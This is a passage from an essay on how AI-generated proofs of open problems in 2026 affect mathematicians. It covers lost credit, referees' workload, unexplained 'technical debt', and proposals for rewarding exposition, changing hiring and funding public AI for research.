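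Bad citation in the October papers, which Calegari also criticised, is a documented harm, but it was not universal. Roman Sauer, a geometer, recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and the solutions cited the two papers that had developed it. He was stunned, called the solutions "deeply creative", and concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do.

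Missing citations are also among the easier harms to repair. In September the Advisory Group told AI companies to search the literature for every idea related to a proof and to cite the paper that introduced it, even if the model had found the idea independently. The group noted that language models make such improvements easy, though perhaps not to the standard expected of a person. The searches are also affordable for a company that can pay to attempt 4,000 problems.

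Nestor Guillen starts from the same fact as Wilton, that AI learned from human mathematics, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He regards language models as a cultural technology that lets people use what others have accumulated, so he thinks a good idea from a model should be a source of pride for all mathematicians. He was encouraged that Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa considerable credit for the ideas behind the September results on fluids. Guillen distinguishes the technology from the companies that sell it. His view may console the profession as a whole, but shared pride does not help an individual mathematician get a job.

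Secrecy could do more lasting damage than missing citations. Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, describes the fear that an AI company which learns of a promising approach could spend tens of millions of dollars to finish the proof before the people who thought of it. Mathematicians would then have good reason to keep their ideas to themselves. The Navier–Stokes dispute shows that a rumour can start such a race, but one case with disputed facts cannot show that mathematicians in general have become more secretive. Mathematicians had some reason for secrecy long before AI because they competed with each other for priority, but a company with 10,000 agents can catch up more quickly.

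### The time of referees

Weinreich notes that even before AI, editors often struggled to find a single referee for an excellent paper. AI makes papers much easier to write, but experts still need as much effort to judge them. If submissions increase, each paper, including careful human work, either waits longer or gets a worse reading.

There is already evidence of this. In June, Simanaitis (2026) quoted a New York Times report that journal editors were complaining of a flood of AI-generated papers that looked plausible but were wrong in ways mathematicians found hard to detect. According to Weinreich, within a week of the Jacobian counterexample in July, tens of follow-up papers appeared, many written with the help of AI.

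The editors, however, are complaining about wrong papers, not the correct solutions in Tao's premise. False proofs waste referees' time whether or not AI also produces correct ones. The complaint supports Tao only if the rewards for solving problems attract both false and correct proofs, which seems likely, since people submit bad proofs hoping to get credit for a solution.

A correct proof with a Lean file is much less of a burden on referees, because they no longer have to hunt for errors. Journals could require such a file, or let AI do a first reading. Weinreich objects to machine refereeing by comparing it to an old chess trick. A beginner plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which guarantees a win and a loss or two draws, but no one would admire the win. Similarly, if AI both writes and referees papers, people only pass messages between machines.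 This objection has some force against a journal with no human readers, but much less against one that uses AI to reject bad papers and sends the rest to human referees.

The October papers took up little of the journals' time because OpenAI did not submit them. Wilton considers this another harm, since a paper outside the journals never gets the scrutiny that helps people digest it. Mathematicians read the papers anyway, and on the day of Tao's lecture Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* was already reporting "cracks" in OpenAI's wall of proofs. By the following week, OpenAI was paying for some of the checking, IBTimes UK reported. Paying checkers can make the work fairer, but it cannot quickly increase the number of people able to do it. Wilton expected the proofs on that one list of favourite problems to take months to check.

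### Technical debt

Cohn's title uses the software term "technical debt" for what unexplained results leave behind. Programmers take on technical debt when they write quick, messy code that works. Every later change then takes extra time until somebody cleans up the code, and the extra time grows as other programs come to depend on it.

In mathematics the debt would grow in a similar way. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem with a proof nobody understands, then uses that theorem to prove a second, and so on up to a tenth. Lean can guarantee that all ten are correct. But a mathematician who wants to know why the tenth is true may have to understand the other nine first. If nobody does, mathematicians gradually lose the ability to judge where the subject should go next.

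Cohn argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people. The results are often full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, which he calls "math slop". Human work frequently goes through the same stage, but mathematicians try not to leave it there. Cleaning up a machine's work is unpleasant, and the profession gives little credit for it. To show what is lost when people can't understand a proof, Cohn cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory. Even assuming the proof is valid, he writes, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has not had the influence one would hope for.

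The Mochizuki case shows that an unexplained proof can be nearly useless, but not that it can harm mathematics. An unexplained proof does harm only if people build on it. There are signs that they will, since OpenAI's October answer to Hilbert's tenth problem already relies on two other papers from the same release.

Nguyen's best point applies here, because mathematicians have long relied on proofs they don't fully understand. Many used the classification of finite simple groups without reading most of its proof, and group theory did not collapse. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a cleaner, revised version of the proof. But the original had a gap for two decades while people were citing it. Formal verification would remove that danger, though mathematicians would still need to understand the proofs.

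Debt is also sometimes worth taking on. A known answer can speed up understanding, as it did with the Jacobian counterexample, and a programmer who ships messy code today may have better tools for cleaning it up next year. When Anthropic's researchers shortened the Riemann proof, they used AI to reduce some of the debt that AI had created. The debt does lasting harm only if AI keeps adding unexplained results faster than people and AI together can explain the important ones. In November, explanations still lagged behind for most of the October release, but two months are too short to reveal a trend.

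### Harm from solving and harm from announcing

Some of these harms come from how AI companies announce their results, but others would continue even if the companies published perfectly. The distinction matters for Tao's sentence, in which he blames the pursuit of solutions rather than how companies announce them.

| What mathematics might lose | Evidence so far | Would a careful release prevent the loss? |
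|---|---|---|
| People who build theory around a problem | Documented in two fields after human solutions, predicted for AI | Only partly, since the famous problem is gone either way |
| Problems suited to students | Predicted, though at least one adviser has acted on the fear | No |
| Credit for earlier ideas | Documented in the October papers | Mostly |
| Openness about unfinished work | Predicted, with one disputed case | No, if companies still race to finish other people's proofs |
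| Referees' time | Documented, mainly for wrong papers | Partly, if Lean files come with the results |
| A literature that people can follow | Early signs | Partly, but people also need time and money afterwards |

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) attacked the October release on both grounds. The association grew out of about 150 emails from mathematicians who had read an early version of Weinreich's essay, and more than 100 of those mathematicians launched it on 9 September. The day after the release, AHM issued a statement accusing OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urging the public to be sceptical of the value of this way of publishing. Those complaints are about the announcement, but the association also objected to testing advanced problems on an internal model at all, and a better-written release would not have answered that objection.

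AHM also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. That rejection is hard to defend for the result on the zeros of the zeta function, which came with a Lean proof and which number theorists could use immediately. AHM's statement is short and does not explain how the release would cause damage, so it is stronger evidence of anger than of harm.

The Advisory Group separated the two questions more carefully. It asked companies to stop such tests, but it also listed what a responsible release should include: citations, readable proofs, the prompts and computing costs, and the number of comparable problems on which the model failed. The group also wanted results kept in archives that no AI company controls, and it asked companies not to treat the results as marketing.

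The percolation conjecture is the closest thing to a test of what solving a problem does, apart from how the solution is announced. Anthropic held no press conference and published no blog post, according to 华尔街见闻. The proof appeared in a public repository, where anyone could inspect it. Duminil-Copin still lost the hope he had expressed days earlier, that a young mathematician would one day show everybody what they had missed, and students of percolation still lost the field's most famous problem. A more considerate announcement could not have prevented either loss, though so far they have lost hope and motivation rather than any mathematics.

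At the other extreme, OpenAI announced a result in October without publishing the proof. The result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics that is the subject of another Millennium problem. According to Lausson (2026), in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*, the company had let only five physicists of its choosing read the proof. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on Mastodon, quoted the Advisory Group's request for immediate release. The group noted that OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which by the company's own account was now complete. In the meantime, other researchers had less reason to look for their own proof because they knew one existed, but they could learn nothing from it.

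## What could be rewarded instead of solutions

Even a considerate release takes a famous problem away from the people working on it. Tao's answer, which he calls "Math 2.0", is to change what mathematicians work towards. In his summary of the lecture, AI tools would sustain the mathematical community and the role of understanding in applying mathematics to the real world. He had declined in August to propose a full programme, and other people have made many of the concrete proposals.

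### What Math 2.0 would involve

In the August essay, Tao compares the present with the crisis in the foundations of mathematics between about 1900 and 1930. Mathematicians had worked with sets without stating precise rules for them, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1901 that the informal rules led to a contradiction. (The set of all sets that do not contain themselves would have to contain itself if it didn't, and not contain itself if it did.) Mathematicians took decades to fix the problem, but the result was a set of explicit axioms that people could later program into computers. Tao expects a similar benefit if mathematicians write down their values, which they have mostly left unstated. The comparison is encouraging, but it is imperfect because nothing forces a department to stop counting theorems the way a contradiction forces mathematicians to change their axioms.

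Textbooks matter for applications. According to the Simons Foundation, Tao told the July congress that engineers and physicists who want to use a field will not dig through the latest research papers. AI models also learned from settled theory, which is good evidence that digesting results into such theory was valuable in the past. It is weaker evidence about the future, since developers can now also train models on proofs that software has checked.

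At Harvard, Tao proposed trying one method on a thousand problems, FAS Current reported. His proposal best shows how AI could produce understanding as well as solutions. Suppose the method solves 300 of the problems, including 280 of the 400 that have a certain symmetry but only 20 of the 600 that lack it. A company would announce 300 solutions, but a mathematician would want to know why the method succeeds 70% of the time with the symmetry and about 3% without it, perhaps starting with the 20 exceptions.

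The 700 failures are essential to that finding, so somebody has to publish them. Tao's essay calls for new venues for negative and partial results. Researchers could still cheat by picking problems that make their method look good. Medical researchers deal with this by registering trials in advance, and mathematicians could publish their list of problems before running the test.

Tao advised Harvard students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose, which applies the same programme to a single person. He has given up some tasks that others might keep, and even has AI maintain the running summary of his views on AI. He is stricter about students, and in the August essay he wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians because "producing correct homework" does not achieve the goal of that training. A beginner cannot easily tell which skills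 will matter. Somebody who leaves routine algebra to AI at 18 may discover at 25 that doing it was what built intuition, so teachers probably have to make part of the choice for students.

### Disclosure, refereeing and citation

Tao's August essay recommends starting from the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen people drafted it over eight months, after a September 2025 conference in Leiden of mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Eleven of its 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. It had more than 130 signatories when it came out, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and later had over 2,600. Christoph Sorger,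 secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, endorsed it without expecting every colleague to agree with every sentence.

One recommendation is that authors add a section to each paper disclosing the tools and computing they used. Tao thinks mathematicians must avoid "at all costs" a situation where authors hide their use of AI because they fear criticism. Authors and journals could adopt the recommendation immediately, and many journals already had guidelines in June. However, an author can technically comply with a sentence about "assistance with drafting", and an editor can't easily prove that the AI did more. Disclosure also depends on how readers react, because job candidates will write short disclosures if hiring committees think less of papers with long ones.

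The drafters also ask authors to make refereeing easier by giving complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. In his comment on this point, Tao goes further. He wants mathematicians to care less about who solved a problem first and more about exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. Departments would have to make most of this change, since they decide what counts towards a job. But if they counted referee reports, some people would write many careless ones or have an AI write them. Editors could limit the damage by rating each report, though this would add to their work.

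Authors are supposed to search for the sources of their ideas and say so when they cannot trace them. Someone could comply by listing a hundred loosely related papers, which would make the two that mattered hard to find. A better rule would be to explain in a sentence what each important source contributed.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met on 22 and 23 October, two weeks after Tao's lecture, and turned some of these aims into advice for departments. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly where AI tools can find the argument with little effort. Participants wanted departments to credit people for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. They also listed contributions that rarely get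 anyone hired at present, such as making good conjectures, maintaining shared projects and working on formal libraries.

Their most practical idea may be that a paper using a result should cite whichever reference helps the reader most, even if it was not the first. For example, somebody using the tile Chair44 could cite Chaim Goodman-Strauss's eight-page account instead of the original 61 pages. Each new exposition would cite the earlier ones, so readers could still trace the history. This rule would give explainers citations, which committees already count, and any author could start following it now. But it would also tempt people to write yet another introduction to a popular theorem and ask their friends to cite it, while unpopular theorems could remain unexplained.

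### Academic credit for explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for a living, proposed a more specific reward three weeks before the lecture. He wants mathematicians to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they have given to a proof of an open problem. A motivated explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" He does not mean popularization; the subject may be one that only experts can follow.

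He contrasts a motivated explanation with a proof. A proof usually starts with definitions, but a motivated explanation may introduce a new object only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Every statement in a proof must be correct, while an explanation may start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. The explanation should also make clear why the theorem was worth stating.

The square root of −1 is a good example. A textbook can define a number i with i² = −1, but that leaves a student wondering why anyone would want one. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution x = 4, because 64 = 60 + 4. Sixteenth-century algebraists had a formula for such equations, but here it gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121. This looks like nonsense, and someone who saw only the formula's result would naturally conclude that the equation has no solution. Rafael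 Bombelli calculated with √−1 as if it were an ordinary number and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. This gives the student a reason to want the new number.

Sanderson admits that there will never be "Lean for motivated explanations". His practical test is to ask, for each new idea, whether it is clear where the idea came from. He considers this close enough to a yes-or-no question. He also acknowledges that the proposal could look self-serving, though his career does not depend on academic credit.

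He illustrates the present incentives with the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce more than two dozen fields of research. Timothy Gowers, its editor, estimated that the book took about half his working time for about five years. He said that winning the Fields Medal had left him freer to take on such projects, and that without it he would probably not have received the offer. There will be few such books if only Fields Medalists are free to explain mathematics at that length.

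Journals would have to publish motivated explanations, and hiring committees would have to read them. The easiest way to game the reward is to invent the motivation. A tidy story about how somebody might have found an idea can be as misleading as a slick proof, and a language model can write one for any theorem within minutes. Sanderson would not mind that the story is fictional, since he likes a genre called "discovery fiction". The explanation should be judged by whether it works on readers. A journal could give a few mathematicians the first half, stop just before the new definition, and ask what they would try next. The explanation works if some of them come close to the definition. This test would be slow, and it would work poorly on referees who already knew the subject.

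### Hiring by talk and examination

Four days before the lecture, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT proposed that hiring and graduate education rely more on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work. A paper alone would no longer be decisive evidence of ability. They want to reward "intellectual agency", by which they mean deep understanding, judgment, vision, communication and care for a shared mathematical culture.

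Oral examinations test understanding better than papers do, because a candidate can publish a proof without understanding it but will have trouble explaining what happens if you drop the second hypothesis. Departments already run job talks and doctoral defences, so they wouldn't need to create a new institution. Etingof and Gerovitch also respect mathematicians who choose not to use AI, and an examination at a blackboard treats those mathematicians the same as everyone else.

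Examining applicants takes a lot of time. If 400 people apply for a post and three examiners spend two hours with each, that comes to 2,400 hours of work. Examining only 20 people would reduce the total to 120 hours, but somebody has to choose the 20. The obvious way is to look at the applicants' papers, so publication counts would still decide who gets examined. The Harvard participants suggested new application documents, such as explanatory videos and statements on communication, which might help with the first cut, although AI can write a video script as easily as a paper.

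Examinations also reward confidence, fluent English and quick answers rather than depth, and some excellent mathematicians think slowly. Letting candidates choose the topic and return to a question the next day would be fairer, but would take even more of the examiners' time. Examinations would also bring back the older danger David Bessis described, that committees favour their friends, because an impression from a conversation is much harder to challenge than a theorem.

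### Subtracting what AI can do

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, would still judge papers but change what earns credit. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that assessors subtract every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. They would credit what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organising a theory. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries mathematicians further with less effort but leaves them to decide where to go.

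Assessors would apply the same subtraction to every paper, so they would not need to find out who had used AI. This avoids a weakness of disclosure rules, which penalize candidates who admit using it. A candidate would gain nothing by hiding an AI-written lemma if a human-written one would earn no credit either.

Under this rule, an author's credit depends on how many attempts the assessors give the model. Suppose a model finds a paper's key observation in 2% of attempts. In one attempt it will almost certainly fail, and the author gets full credit. In 50 independent attempts it has about a 64% chance of finding the observation, and the author may get none. Assessors would also have to use a model trained before the paper appeared, since a later one may have learned the argument from the paper. And authors could game the rule by moving to obscure subjects where models have little training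 material, whether or not those subjects deserve the attention.

An AI system reproduced Ronnie Cheng's paper on matroids, a piece of ordinary research, without seeing it. Under Guo's rule, Cheng would get credit for choosing the problem but little for the proof. The Harvard participants instead want to value the expertise that people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, "including when AI-generated work overlaps these contributions". Their rule is better for students, who do the work partly to learn how to do it. Guo's rule seems more suitable for a major prize, where the judges are looking for something that nobody else could easily have supplied.

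The proposal also conflicts with Sanderson's. Guo lists expanding omitted steps and reorganising an exposition among the things AI tools do well. If assessors subtract these, much of the work of making proofs readable will get no credit, and the rest will get less as models improve. Mathematicians could reward digestion for its usefulness or reward only what AI cannot do, but these two standards would lead to different judgments of a growing number of papers.

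### Whether an AI can receive credit

Guo's rule takes credit away from people without giving it to the machine. The Leiden Declaration is more explicit and recommends that both credit and responsibility remain with humans. One reason it gives is that AI output rests on the collective work of many people, which a machine's name on a theorem would obscure. The recommendation on responsibility is easier to defend. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for Dutch mathematics that takes up Tao's idea of Math 2.0, argues that society has ways to hold people accountable but no way to hold AI accountable.

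Credit is harder because it also shows readers where an idea came from. If a model produced the decisive idea after a single prompt, and the rules allow credit only to humans, the person who typed the prompt may get credit for an idea that no human had. That rule would then reward the kind of effortless solution that Tao wants to discourage. Mathematicians are already less strict in practice. Michael Rubinstein titled his page of checks on the Riemann proof "Alpöge/Claude", and Levent Alpöge said that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude".

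Prominently crediting a named model, however, gives its developer free advertising. The declaration warns that publicity tends to exaggerate the role of automated tools and undervalue the earlier human work. Guo suggests that public disclosures should describe what the tools did but normally omit the product's name, and that the technical details should go in a separate record.

Stating who did what on each paper might satisfy most people on both sides. The Harvard participants pointed to the laboratory sciences, where large teams state who did the investigation, analysis, validation and writing. If a paper did not separate these roles, all its authors would have to understand it in detail and answer for its claims. A similar statement could record that a model found the main construction, with only people listed as authors. Hiring committees could then see that the author had not found it,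 which is what they need to know, and historians would have an accurate record. People could still lie about who did what, as they can now about what their human co-authors contributed.

### Harder problems and bigger questions

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University is less worried about rules, because he thinks the profession's real work still needs doing. He concedes that AI can now easily generate results that would have made respectable publications a year ago. But he thinks this disrupts only a narrow routine, in which mathematicians find a problem too hard, make up an easier version, solve it and then vary the details. He advises them to solve harder problems and "think bigger thoughts".

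The first piece of advice quickly became dated. Avigad wrote that AI had solved open problems by tirelessly combining available techniques, with the whole literature at hand, and that some questions would need new ideas, though he added that AI might soon have those too. OpenAI's mass release came out the next day, and the geometer Roman Sauer called two of its solutions "deeply creative". The Riemann proof followed in November. Harder problems may still be good ones to work on with AI, but it no longer looks safe to tackle them without it.

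His second piece of advice does not depend on what AI can do. Mathematicians choose their own questions, and Avigad's example is Bernhard Riemann. In 1853, Riemann offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture he had to give to qualify as a teacher, and Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space with any number of dimensions, and separated the shape of a space from how one measures distances in it. It was published only in 1868, after Riemann's death, and was later essential to Einstein's theory of general relativity. Avigad credits Matthew Ballard with the observation that no training by trial and reward could have evaluated Riemann's decisions, because the benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear.

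This is a strong argument for leaving room for ambitious questions, but it also poses a problem for anyone designing a new reward, because a hiring committee cannot wait six decades either. Felix Klein, who was a young mathematician when the lecture appeared, remembered that much of it seemed "dark and difficult to understand", and a referee might have said the same of a bad paper. If funders paid for bold questions, they would get many grand programmes and have no quick way to identify one as important as Riemann's. The traditional solution is to give people secure posts and leave them alone, which works only if the committee chose well.

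### Public AI for researchers

New rewards would do little about the gap between mathematicians and AI companies. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (17 September 2026), Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a number theorist in Montreal, called for publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. The title refers to the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Under the proposal, every researcher would have free basic access, and those who needed teams of agents or large amounts of computing would apply for them.

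He has four objections to leaving such systems in private hands. Some research involves confidential data. Unpublished ideas in a prompt might reach a system that could build on them. Companies gain from speed and spectacle, while science also needs attribution and careful exposition. And the strongest models are available only to people whom the companies employ or select. On the third point he gives the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to the record on bounded gaps between primes. AI-assisted efforts surpassed it within days. (An assessor who applied Guo's rule to Stadlmann's paper with the newest model might have given it little credit.)

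Koukoulopoulos does not want anyone to withhold stronger results, and he accepts that public AI could not stop companies from pursuing them. He proposes it as an independent alternative for scientists. Governments would have to act, and he thinks the timing is good because Canada and the European Union are moving closer together and both are spending on computing. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The EU has called for up to seven very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least twice as much in additional investment.

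C$1 billion over five years is C$200 million a year. If an effort on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost C$5 million, the whole annual budget would pay for 40 of them. That many would be plenty for mathematics, but this rough estimate excludes the cost of developing a good enough model, and the same machines would have to serve every other science.

Public ownership also would not change what people want to do with the machines. Applicants would still have good reason to promise a famous theorem, and a laboratory that had to justify its budget to ministers might count theorems as eagerly as any company. The committee that allocates computing time could prevent some of this by requiring a plan for explaining the results, with money set aside for the people who would do it. That requirement would probably improve understanding more than public ownership alone. Privacy is the strongest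 argument for public ownership, since a public system with enforceable rules would let mathematicians try out unfinished ideas without worrying that a competitor might benefit.

### What institutions have done since October

The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, also published a report at the end of October. According to the release that Tao (2026) quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the report's priorities include research assessment, publication, independent verification, education and access to AI. The Academy expects human experts to remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas, judging whether AI results are reliable and bringing discoveries into wider use.

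Research assessment is the most powerful item. Britain grades its universities' research in a national exercise, and the grades affect how much public money each university receives. If the assessors gave an outstanding exposition the same grade as an outstanding theorem, every department in the country would have a financial reason to hire people who write them. Departments would also quickly learn what an exposition has to look like to get the top grade. The Academy's members have reason to expect this problem, since the familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from an article on such audits.

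So far there have been many more recommendations than changes. The Harvard participants said departments could act on some of the advice on hiring and review immediately, but acknowledged that this might temporarily add to faculty's burden. Brune and van Erven, who want higher status for people who digest and communicate results, published their text on 27 November as a draft for discussion at a workshop on 4 December. None of these documents is binding on departments, journals or funders, and there is little public sign that any department, journal or funder has yet rewritten its rules in response.

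AI developers have done slightly more, mostly with money. OpenAI has paid for some of the checking of its October papers, pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation and promised better citations. The Advisory Group (AGMAI) asked for more than this, but it has no power over any company's decisions. It formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an external advisory board and they chose to set up an independent group instead. Its nine members are unpaid.

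Two months is little time for universities to respond, and many departments had already advertised next year's posts when Tao spoke. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia to slow AI's effects on the profession. The slow start is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians reject the proposals. But Frank Calegari pointed out that hiring and publishing are the parts of the problem that mathematicians control. The hiring round that begins in autumn 2027 will be the first in which departments have had a full year to change what they ask for.
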